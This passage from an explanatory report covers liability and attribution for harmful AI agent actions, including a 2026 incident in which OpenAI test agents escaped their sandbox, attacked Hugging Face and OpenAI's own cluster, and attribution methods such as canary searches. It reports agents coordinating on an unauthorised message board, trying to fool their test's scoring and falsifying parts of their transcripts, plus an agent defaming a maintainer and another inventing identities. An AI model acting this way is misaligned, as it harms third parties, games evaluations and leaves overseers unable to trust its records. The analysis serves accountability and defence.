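Contracts can matter more than lost provenance, as this hypothetical example shows. A wholesaler hires a software contractor to remove duplicate entries from its customer database. The contractor uses an AI agent that it built on a model bought through a relay. The agent deletes the live records and the only backup. Rebuilding the records costs the wholesaler $120,000, and it misses orders that would have earned it $180,000, so its total loss is $300,000.

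**The wholesaler claims from the contractor.** It does not need to know which model the agent used. The database log shows that the contractor's login deleted the records, and giving any agent permission to delete the only backup was careless. But the contract excludes lost profits and caps the contractor's liability at $100,000, so the wholesaler recovers that amount and bears the other $200,000.

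The wholesaler considers suing the relay or the model provider but decides against it. It has no contract with either, and courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely economic loss. It would also have to show which model the agent had used and what the relay or provider had done wrong.

The contractor seeks compensation from the relay, which it suspects of secretly substituting a cheaper model. The relay deletes its logs after 30 days, and testing the service now would not show which model it delivered on the day of the accident. The contractor would also have to prove that the advertised model would have left the records intact. In any case, the relay's terms cap its liability at the past year's fees, which were $3,000. The relay pays that amount to end the dispute.

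**The relay seeks compensation from the model provider.** The provider's terms forbid resale, so the relay is itself in breach. They also require the customer to indemnify the provider for claims arising from the customer's use. The relay recovers nothing. If the wholesaler had sued the provider and won, the provider could have recovered the damages from the relay, but only up to what the relay could pay.

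| Party | Pays out or loses | Recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Contractor | $100,000 | $3,000 | $97,000 |
| Relay | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |
| Model provider | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose every log had survived and proved that the relay substituted the model. The relay's cap would still limit the contractor's recovery to $3,000, unless the logs also showed deliberate deception, which a cap cannot excuse in many legal systems. The contractor might then recover its full $100,000, if the relay had that much. The wholesaler would still be $200,000 short because its own contract with the contractor prevents it from recovering that amount.

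So the missing logs cost the contractor up to $97,000 and the wholesaler nothing. If the wholesaler had negotiated a $1 million cap and no exclusion for lost profits, it could have claimed the whole $300,000 without learning the model's name, but recovering it would have depended on the contractor's ability to pay. If the contractor had $50,000 of its own and $150,000 of insurance, the wholesaler would have received at most $200,000 and lost the other $100,000.

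The result would be different if the contractor had deleted an individual's family photographs in the European Union. If the agent was defective and new enough for the EU's directive to apply, the contractor would be liable as its manufacturer, even if it had built the agent only for its own use. The cap would not limit the individual's claim. The individual could also claim from the model's developer if a defect in the model had made the agent defective.

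### Who bears the cost upstream

Hu and colleagues propose a way to divide responsibility along such a chain. They measure a party's causal contribution by how much its decisions raised the probability of harm:

contribution = P(harm) − P(harm without that party's decisions)

Responsibility is then proportional to contribution, counting only parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Suppose the agent had a 6% chance of deleting the records with the cheap model and a 2% chance with the advertised one. The relay contributed 4 percentage points. Without the contractor's permission to delete, the chance would have been zero, so the contractor contributed 6 points. If both could have foreseen the harm and no responsibility falls on regulators or other institutions, the contractor is 60% responsible and the relay 40%.

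On a loss of $300,000, the contractor would bear $180,000 and the relay $120,000, leaving none of the loss for the wholesaler. Under the contracts, the amounts were $97,000 and $3,000 respectively. Working out the fairer split would take good logs and probably many reruns of the agent, and Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe each party's contribution directly. But a court can compensate the wholesaler without knowing the split, as long as one liable party can pay. The suppliers can argue about their shares afterwards.

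The split matters more for preventing the next accident. If substituting the cheap model saves the relay $1,000 a year per customer, and one customer in 100 has an accident like this each year, the cap limits the relay's expected cost to 0.01 × $3,000 = $30 per customer, so it gains by continuing. If it had to pay its full $120,000 share each time, the expected cost would be $1,200 and substitution would lose money. Holding the nearest party liable can therefore compensate the victim while leaving the relay little reason to change.

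A contractor in this position could insist on a higher cap, or buy from a supplier that keeps its logs for longer. It has a reason to do either only if it expects to pay for accidents itself, which is the best argument for making the nearest party liable. But small contractors may lack the bargaining power, since large AI providers tend to offer standard terms that disclaim liability.

The hardest objection to answer is that the liable party may be unable to pay. Many unofficial model resellers are individuals who do not clearly identify themselves, and even if found, they are unlikely to be able to pay a large judgment. The European Union's directive lets an injured person claim the whole sum from any one of several liable companies, so the others must cover a bankrupt supplier's share. If none can pay, member states may compensate the victim from a special scheme, but they do not have to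 create one.

The law sometimes deliberately allows the loss to stop partway up the chain. Under the directive, a manufacturer can agree not to recover its losses from a small software company that supplied a defective component. This protects small developers from ruin, and the injured person can still claim from both companies.

The analysis so far assumes that the injured party dealt with someone they can identify, as Moffatt did with the airline and the wholesaler did with its contractor. If an unknown agent breaks into a company's network, the company has no supplier to question and no contract to enforce. It must first find out who was running the agent.

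## Tracing harmful agent actions: the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and other cases

A company that finds an intruder in its network can search its logs for the commands the intruder ran, the network addresses they came from and the passwords or keys used to get in. If the intruder was an AI agent, the logs may record everything it did but not which model it used or who its operator was (the person or organisation that deployed it and set its task).

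### Why an action is harder to trace than an image

The picture of the flooded street was a file, so a signed record or a watermark could travel with it. An action may leave no such file. When the contractor's agent deleted the wholesaler's customer records, it left an empty database and a line in the database log. The database wrote that line, so the line can't carry a mark from the model. The command is usually too short and too exact to hold a text watermark. Some actions produce content, such as a blog post or an email, and methods for marking content may then help.

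The model provider has the other half of the evidence. The model writes out a command, and the operator's software runs it and sends the result back to the model. The provider's log can therefore contain the account, the task and a copy of each command. But the work of programmers and security testers produces similar commands all day, so the provider may have no reason to look at these and doesn't know that they caused harm. The victim knows about the harm but can't tell whose account was behind it.

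An agent may also reach its victim through several other parties, by logging in with stolen passwords or taking over someone else's server. The victim's log then contains the names of people who had nothing to do with the attack. This resembles provenance laundering because a false name replaces the true one, but the people named did not pass on or vouch for anything.

To connect the two halves, an investigator needs a detail that appears in both, such as a password or server name. Someone on each side must also be willing to share what they know.

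### What Hugging Face could see

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The tests ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no open internet access. Agents got out of the sandbox and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into parts of the internal systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards.

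Hugging Face could not see that the attack came from OpenAI. The agents worked partly through an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. They stored files in a stranger's account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and logged in to Hugging Face with users' credentials they had found exposed on the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported in a later update to its first statement that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

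Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system that carried out many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved, and suggested that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. Neither guess covered the actual case, in which OpenAI was running its own unreleased model. Investigators would also have had trouble identifying the model by comparing its answers with those of known models, because nobody outside OpenAI had access to it.

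More data would not necessarily have helped Hugging Face identify the model behind the attack. While stopping the attack, the company recovered some of the agents' own logs from the hijacked application. Its later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face already had records of more than 17,000 of these when it published its first account, but it could not tell from these detailed records which model had generated the actions.

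Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself.

Not knowing the source of the attack could have had serious consequences. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Nothing Hugging Face published on 16 July ruled out such a model as the source. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

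### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under 16 July, working from a conference talk by OpenAI.)

Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and began shutting the tests down, but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It had also found the same Organization 1 account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its role the next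 day.

None of these clues was conclusive alone. Two unrelated intruders can find the same exposed password, and the name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's evidence might have meant that OpenAI was another victim. OpenAI was in a sense a victim, since its own agents had broken into that server too. The case became convincing because three details matched, and each company could see the match only after the other described what it had found.

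OpenAI recognised the agents as its own nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and seven days after the attack ended. The case was easy in one respect, because OpenAI was both the model provider and the operator. It did not have to identify a customer or question a relay operator, and it had the agents' full transcripts.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, after another alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI therefore had its half of the evidence before the attack, but the people who could have acted on it did not understand its significance.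 OpenAI estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The delay mattered even though Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems, because between 13 and 19 July agents turned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. If OpenAI had recognised the agents as its own on 13 July, it could have shut down the tests six days earlier.

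### What the provider's records added

OpenAI's transcripts included the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, read about 1,300 transcripts and concluded instead that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's technical report still emphasises the search for solutions, so even those with access to the same records do not fully agree about the motive.

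The transcripts also show why it can be hard to tell which agent was behind an action. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. Some assigned work to other agents, which divided it up and passed it on, so the agent that ran a command was not always the one that had proposed it. The attack could still be traced to OpenAI because all the agents were its own. If agents belonging to several customers had shared the board, tracing a command to an account might have led to a customer whose agent was following instructions from another customer's agent.

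Even with OpenAI's help, the order of events was hard to establish. The transcripts it supplied had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them. A victim that knows only that something happened at 16:07 would struggle to use such a record.

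Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so investigators should check an agent's record of its own actions against logs the agent could not alter. OpenAI reports that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs its monitors read.

### Four other investigations

The table applies the four questions from the flooded street complaint to this case and four others. Each cell shows who answered the question and how quickly.

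| Case | Was it AI? | Which model? | Which account or operator? | Who must answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, a week after the attack ended | OpenAI, at the same time | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |
| Espionage campaign using Claude, 2025 | Anthropic, on detecting it | Anthropic, on detecting it | Anthropic found the accounts within about ten days | Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group |
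| Blog post attacking a matplotlib maintainer, February 2026 | The agent's profile, immediately | Nobody | The operator, within about ten days, but anonymously | Unanswered |
| Break-ins by Claude during tests, 2026 | Anthropic, up to about seven months later | Anthropic, at the same time | Anthropic, at the same time | Anthropic took responsibility for the fixes |
| Break-in by a Meta model during a test, 2026 | Meta; date of detection not public in early August | Press reports, in August | Meta, in August | Meta was still investigating in August |

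In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts that used its coding tool, Claude Code. It banned the accounts and alerted the affected organisations. In November it reported that the activity was an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and that the attackers had broken into a few of them. The attackers had divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude that they worked for a security firm.

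Anthropic, the provider, started this investigation itself. It could see from its logs whom the attackers were targeting, so it didn't have to wait for a victim to complain. But it needed further evidence to connect the accounts to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic expressed high confidence in that conclusion, but security researchers criticised it for not publishing the technical details that would have let others check it.

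In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Its profile presented it as an AI, which suggested that an AI had written the post, but outsiders could not rule out that a person had written or ordered it.

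The operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and denied having told the agent to write the post. The operator also described switching between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. This splits the provider's part of the evidence among several companies. One might have the request to research Shambaugh and another the request to write the post, and neither request would necessarily look alarming on its own. A text watermark might have narrowed the search if the provider of the model that wrote the post had used one.

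**Anthropic's tests.** OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

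In these cases the victims had not begun to investigate. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package under a newly created account, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The package registry's security system removed it after about an hour. The removal protected other users but did not reveal that the package came from an AI company's test.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search turned up a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems in January. Anthropic did not discover this until August, although its logs had contained the evidence for about seven months.

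The first three incidents also involved an intermediary. The security-testing company Irregular supplied the test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake, while Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, so each company had part of the explanation. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies and approached the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

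In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed one of its models had behaved similarly. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, citing people familiar with the matter, and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular was again the testing partner. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking Meta when it had first detected the activity and when it had told the affected organisations. Without those dates, nobody outside the companies can judge how quickly the activity was traced.

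EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own tests of agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real open-source maintainers. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and reported that the attempts failed. A maintainer who received such a message would have had much less evidence that an AI was behind it than Shambaugh had, because the agent he dealt with presented itself as an agent.

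### Whether ordinary investigation is enough

None of these investigations needed a new system for tracing agents. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched passwords, a server name and a storage account, as investigators might have done with a human intruder. They made the connection four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and probably would have made it without the disclosure, since OpenAI would still have asked for the credentials to be revoked. Hugging Face also repelled the attack before anyone knew its source. On this view, companies should spend on better security and logging, and use their existing methods for attribution.

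That is a reasonable argument for improving logs first, but those methods were slower than the agents. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from their first command on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Finding the source took more than a week, which may be soon enough for a lawsuit but is too late to ask a provider to suspend the account during the attack.

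The investigations also depended on cooperation. When the model or operator was identified, the information came from the company that ran the model, the operator, or people with inside knowledge. No victim worked it out from its own evidence. OpenAI preserved the files, asked Hugging Face about them and admitted what the answer meant. An operator who had planned the attack would have had strong reasons not to do this. If the agents had belonged to a customer using a relay, OpenAI would also have needed the relay's help. If they had used an open-weight model on the attacker's own computers, there would have been no provider to ask.

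Outsiders still depended on OpenAI for information after it came forward. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes people in the industry pressing the company for information in July. Wijk and colleagues received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted any important redactions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents, which matters for judging how far the agents departed from their instructions.

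The known cases, like those of the stock pictures and contractors' reports, are only the ones somebody noticed, so they probably make tracing look easier than it is. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and two of the affected organisations would otherwise have had no reason to look.

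## Agent identities, logs and canaries: linking an action to an account

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term agent attribution for linking an agent's observed action to the account responsible for the model calls behind it. A company under attack from an unknown agent should not have to wait for the operator or the model provider to come forward, and researchers have proposed three ways to find the account sooner. The agent could identify itself when it acts, the parties behind it could keep logs that can be matched with each other, or an investigator could plant distinctive text where the agent will read it and ask providers which account received it. An intermediary can break the link between action and account in all three approaches, though at different points.

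### Agents that identify themselves

An agent identifier works much like a car's number plate. When an agent contacts a website, it presents a code that leads to a record of who runs the agent. Alan Chan and colleagues discussed such identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024).

A website may know who runs an agent without knowing what the agent is allowed to do. Authenticated delegation, which Tobin South and colleagues advocated in a 2025 position paper, is meant to let others verify the agent's authority. For example, a customer might sign a statement that an agent may spend up to $500 on train tickets this week. The railway could check the signature, see who authorized the agent, and refuse an order for $600. But Nian, Yuan and colleagues point out in *Auditable Agents* (2026) that this establishes only who is permitted to act. Tracing who caused an outcome after several agents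 have passed a task along remains largely unsolved.

The website also has to know that the identifier is genuine. Browsers and automated programs name themselves in a line of text called a user-agent string, but any program can send any name. A signed web request is harder to fake. The agent's software signs part of the request with a private key, which an impostor would not have, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the operator has published.

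Designers must also decide how often an agent proves its identity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from once per session to once per message. Frequent proofs let an investigator trace more of what the agent did, but they also make it easier for a website to build a history of the agent's behaviour.

NIST, the US standards agency, was among the bodies working on agent identity in 2026. A common standard would let websites read identifiers from many companies, but it would not by itself require agents to carry one, so an attacker could leave it out. Websites could block agents without an identifier if they could reliably tell those agents from people.

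Identifiers are also less precise when a company runs agents for many customers. If the company signs every request with its own key, the website can identify the company but not the customer. A similar problem can arise within a single customer's account. In a Chinese system that He and colleagues describe, an agent can create sub-agents that share its key, so a signature identifies the group but not which agent acted.

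### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which gives even a legitimate company a reason not to identify its agent. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent that can shop for the user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

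Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Mondaq, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers, and Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined its advertising. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's store. According to the Harvard JOLT Digest, the judge distinguished the customer's consent from Amazon's permission and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission.

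The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, suspended the order within about a week (SiliconANGLE, *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon*, 2026) and vacated it on 4 August. The decision depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the agent taking screenshots of the browser, sending them to Perplexity's servers and receiving navigation instructions in return. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The federal anti-hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer. The court treated the agent as a tool, so it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

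Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray note that courts might treat an agent differently if the agent's own servers contact the website, and that Amazon may still enforce its terms of service.

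Amazon had the opposite problem from Hugging Face. It could see which customer account the agent was using, because the agent worked inside that customer's browser, but it could not easily tell that an agent was involved. If the agent ordered the wrong product, Amazon's log would show the customer's account but might not show that software had made the choice. After this ruling, federal anti-hacking law gives companies with a design like Comet's little reason to identify their agents, although contracts and new legislation could still give them one.

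### Logs that fit together

When several agents share a task, investigators need a record of each handover. Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well logs preserve the chain of handovers. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions that an investigator can trace back to the person or organisation that started the task. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the investigator can name for each action, counting back from whoever carried it out and stopping at the first gap.

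If there are n actions, dᵢ parties in the true chain behind action i, and rᵢ parties that the logs reveal before the first gap, then:

completeness = (number of actions for which rᵢ = dᵢ) / n

depth = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Suppose the contractor who deleted the wholesaler's database had used two agents, and each of these four steps should have left a record:

1. The contractor gives the job to a planning agent.
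2. The planning agent passes it to a cleaning agent.
3. The cleaning agent calls a database tool.
4. The tool deletes the customer records.

The true chains contain one, two, three and four parties. With every record intact, completeness is 100% and depth is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5.

If the second record is missing, the investigator can still trace the contractor's own instruction but knows nothing about the second step. The investigator can trace the third step only to the cleaning agent, and the deletion only to the tool and the cleaning agent. Completeness falls to 1/4, or 25%, and depth to (1 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. Although three of the four records survive, the investigator can no longer trace the deletion to the contractor.

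| Missing record | Completeness | Depth | Parties named for the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5 | All four |
| 1. Contractor to planning agent | 0% | 1.5 | Tool, cleaning agent, planning agent |
| 2. Planning agent to cleaning agent | 25% | 1.0 | Tool, cleaning agent |
| 3. Cleaning agent to tool | 50% | 1.0 | Tool |
| 4. The deletion itself | 75% | 1.5 | None |

Depth alone can mislead. It is 1.5 whether the first or the last record is missing, but without the first record, no action can be traced to the contractor. The most valuable record for finding an account is the one that connects the first agent to a customer, and an intermediary may be the only party that has it.

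A log can also list every event and still omit a detail needed to check whether a rule was followed. If the wholesaler's contract required a person to approve each deletion, and the log had no field for approvals, nobody could tell from the log whether the contractor had complied. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record.

The investigator must also be able to trust the log. Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they are protected against changes. The weakest have no protection. Next are logs that only accept additions, then logs in which each entry contains a hash of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. The strongest are signed logs, which an outsider can check without relying on the company's own system. A company cannot fix a weak log by signing it later, because the signature shows only that nobody has changed the log since it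 was signed.

Good logging seems to add little delay. In a test by Nian and colleagues, a program that checked and recorded each tool call before it ran added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But they were testing their own program, and it recorded who made each call more reliably than who had delegated the task. They describe combining several companies' partial logs into one reliable account as a problem that is still open.

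Hu and colleagues argue that agents should produce these records continuously, so that someone can step in before the harm becomes irreversible, not just reconstruct what happened afterwards. That could work inside one company, but across several, a single relay that withholds its records leaves a gap. An outsider whose server an agent has attacked also doesn't yet know whose logs to request.

### How a canary search works

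A canary is distinctive content that an investigator places where an agent will read it, so that the model provider can later search its logs for that content. The passwords that connected Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's worked much like accidental canaries. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such matches deliberately. They accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by ordinary methods, but argue that these are too slow for the number of incidents that agents could cause.

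Their protocol relies on an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, to act for the victim. It has four steps:

1. The authority plants canaries in something the agent will read, such as a reply to its message or a file on a server it is exploring.
2. The authority notes when the agent read them, then sends the list of canaries and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
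3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions. It can warn or suspend the accounts itself, or give the results to the authority for further investigation.

Suppose an agent is selling fake concert tickets by text message. An investigator replies as a customer and mentions an invented reference code. To answer, the agent's software has to send this reply to the model, so the code appears in the provider's log beside the operator's account. The code therefore leads to an account, whereas a watermark in the agent's messages could at best show which company's model wrote them.

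The authority can easily plant a canary when the agent answers messages. When the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to predict where it will go next. If the authority predicts wrongly, the agent never reads the canary, so the search misses the account but does not implicate anyone else.

An exact code can also be lost by accident if speech recognition transcribes it wrongly or the agent's software leaves it out when summarising a long conversation. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use semantic canaries, features of meaning or style such as a caller's mood or the way a web page is organised. The provider looks for them with a classifier.

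Many innocent conversations involve an angry caller, so that feature alone identifies nobody. The authority instead picks a secret combination of features from a longer list, and the provider reports any session in which it finds enough of them. Choosing five features from a list of 30 gives 142,506 possible combinations. If the threshold is three, the provider reports every session in which it finds at least three of the five.

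### What the tests found

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when the operator did not interfere. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into conversations and every code they planted in test servers' responses. On web pages, survival depended on placement, and the best-placed visible codes survived more than 60% of the time even when another model extracted the page's contents first.

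The tests of semantic canaries covered three settings. The communication test used about 200,000 synthetic conversations, of which some 180,000 were left unmarked to measure false matches. The web test compared marked copies of real pages from a public archive with about 200,000 unmarked pages. In the cyber test, an agent tried to find hidden flags in 15 purpose-built hacking challenges.

| Setting | Canaries planted | Threshold | Marked sessions found | False matches | Wrong candidates per 10,000 sessions |
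|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 5 | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 150 |
| Communication, stricter | 9 | 6 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 20 |
| Web | 5 | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 1,060 |
| Web, stricter | 7 | 6 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 23 |
| Cyber | 5 | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 360 |
| Cyber, stricter | 7 | 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 180 |

The cyber figures are rough because Chocron and colleagues measured false matches on only 150 sessions. The marked examples in the web and cyber tests were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text and may have made the canaries look easier to find than they are.

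Recovery falls when the operator rewrites incoming text before it reaches the model. With five canaries and a threshold of three, general rewriting cut recovery in conversations from 96.4% to 83.1%. When the operator knew the full list of possible canaries, but not which five were in use, recovery fell to 19.2%. Recovery from web pages was higher, at 93.9%, probably because a page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text. In the cyber setting, recovery fell to 71.4%.

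Rewriting can also make the operator's agent worse at its job, because the canaries it removes are part of the information the agent needs. In runs with six canaries, rewriting cut the share of hacking challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%. Chocron and colleagues caution that they measured these losses with different numbers of canaries than they used for the results above, so the rewriting that reduced recovery to 19.2% may have harmed performance less.

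Planting more canaries seems to help. With nine in each conversation, recovery was 84.7% after the same informed rewriting. But recovery without rewriting was 100% in that test, compared with the 99.4% that Chocron and colleagues report for nine canaries with a threshold of four. The difference suggests that the test used a lower threshold, which would also produce more false matches.

### From a match to an accusation

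Suppose a provider searches 10,000 sessions, one of which belongs to the ticket-selling agent. The looser setting returns about 150 innocent sessions and very probably the right one, so fewer than one match in 150 is the agent's. The stricter setting returns about 20 innocent sessions and has a 79% chance of including the right one, so a match picked at random has about one chance in 26 of being the agent's.

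A provider that suspended every matching account would therefore punish mostly innocent customers. Chocron and colleagues intend the results as a shortlist for review, through the provider's abuse process or a legal process, before anyone acts on them. The review should usually be quick, because the provider can read the session and see whether the model was selling tickets.

The authority could also repeat the test with new canaries and keep only the accounts that match both times. If each account has one session in each search and false matches are independent, two searches at the looser setting leave about two innocent accounts (10,000 × 0.015²). The right account has a 93% chance (0.964²) of matching twice. Both figures are better than those from a single strict search. But independence is doubtful, because a business whose chatbot handles complaints all day will keep receiving messages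 from angry customers and so may match repeatedly.

Exact codes produce hardly any chance matches, but they can still lead to the wrong person. A customer might paste the ticket seller's messages, along with the investigator's reply, into a chatbot and ask whether they look like a scam. The code would then appear under the customer's account. A search engine's AI tool might also innocently read a marked web page. A match shows only that an account's model received the text, so the provider still has to check what the model did next.

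Even when an action is linked to the right account, that account may be stolen. A declared identity carries a related risk, because a website that receives a valid signature may make no further checks, even if the key is stolen.

### The privacy objection

All of these methods make ordinary users easier to trace, as well as harmful ones. Someone who uses an agent to look for a divorce lawyer, compare medical treatments or apply for jobs has good reason not to give every website their name. He et al. argue that platforms have repeatedly exploited identity information, and that individuals and small firms that run agents need protection from this.

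Tracing an action through linked logs works best when companies record prompts, approvals and tool calls in detail and keep the records for a long time, but data protection rules such as the EU's GDPR favour collecting as little data as possible. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and selective recording, but acknowledge that they have not shown which of these would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

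A canary search discloses less to outsiders. The provider runs it internally, the authority sees no unrelated sessions, and ordinary users don't have to register. But the provider has to keep its customers' conversations and run classifiers over those of everyone who was active at the time. The search could also expose legitimate anonymous work. A company could plant canaries on its website to find out which journalist was using an agent to investigate it, or which rival was comparing its prices.

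The main safeguard against this is restricting who may make requests. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and record each one. But their definition of an authority includes platforms' abuse teams and infrastructure companies, some of which have commercial reasons to find out who is behind an agent. A provider could reasonably stop harmful activity at a platform's request but require a court order before revealing a customer's name.

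### Agents that stay anonymous until a legal authority asks

A Chinese proposal is designed to keep agents traceable without telling websites who owns them. It divides the information needed to identify an owner between two government agencies, an arrangement He et al. call split-knowledge binding. They described the system as built and due for public launch in the third quarter of 2026.

The owner first proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number for the owner that does not reveal their name. The Center links this number to the agent's public key and issues a credential. The agent can then prove to a website that a verified person owns it, and the website keeps the proof without learning who that person is.

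If the agent defrauds a shop, a legal authority can order the Center to hand over the reference number for that agent, and then order the Ministry to turn the number into a name. Neither agency can link the agent to a name on its own, so a thief or a dishonest official would need data from both. The shop can't trace the owner itself and has to persuade the authorities to act. He and colleagues defend this restriction because it also keeps the owner's identity from companies that would misuse it.

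The obvious weakness is that both agencies belong to one state. He and colleagues acknowledge that no technical barrier stops the state from compelling both, and that the owner is not notified of a trace made in a legal proceeding. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to check how often the state identifies people. They also warn that a power introduced for serious crimes could spread to minor offences. Several of them work for organisations involved in the system, and they acknowledge that this threatens their independence.

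They compare their design with a cryptographic one in which several parties must each contribute part of a key before anyone can identify the owner. They concede that the cryptographic design would resist abuse better, but say it would be harder to run nationally and that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway. They argue that adopting either kind of escrow should depend on whether courts effectively constrain the tracing authority, and they leave open whether China meets that condition.

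The system also covers only agents whose owners take part, and participation was voluntary when He and colleagues wrote. An agent that breaks into a server has no reason to present a credential. Somebody who wants to hide could also pay another person to act as the owner. That person would verify their identity once, and any number of agents could then be linked to it. The trace would correctly find the registered owner, who might have no idea what the agents had done.

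### When the account belongs to a reseller

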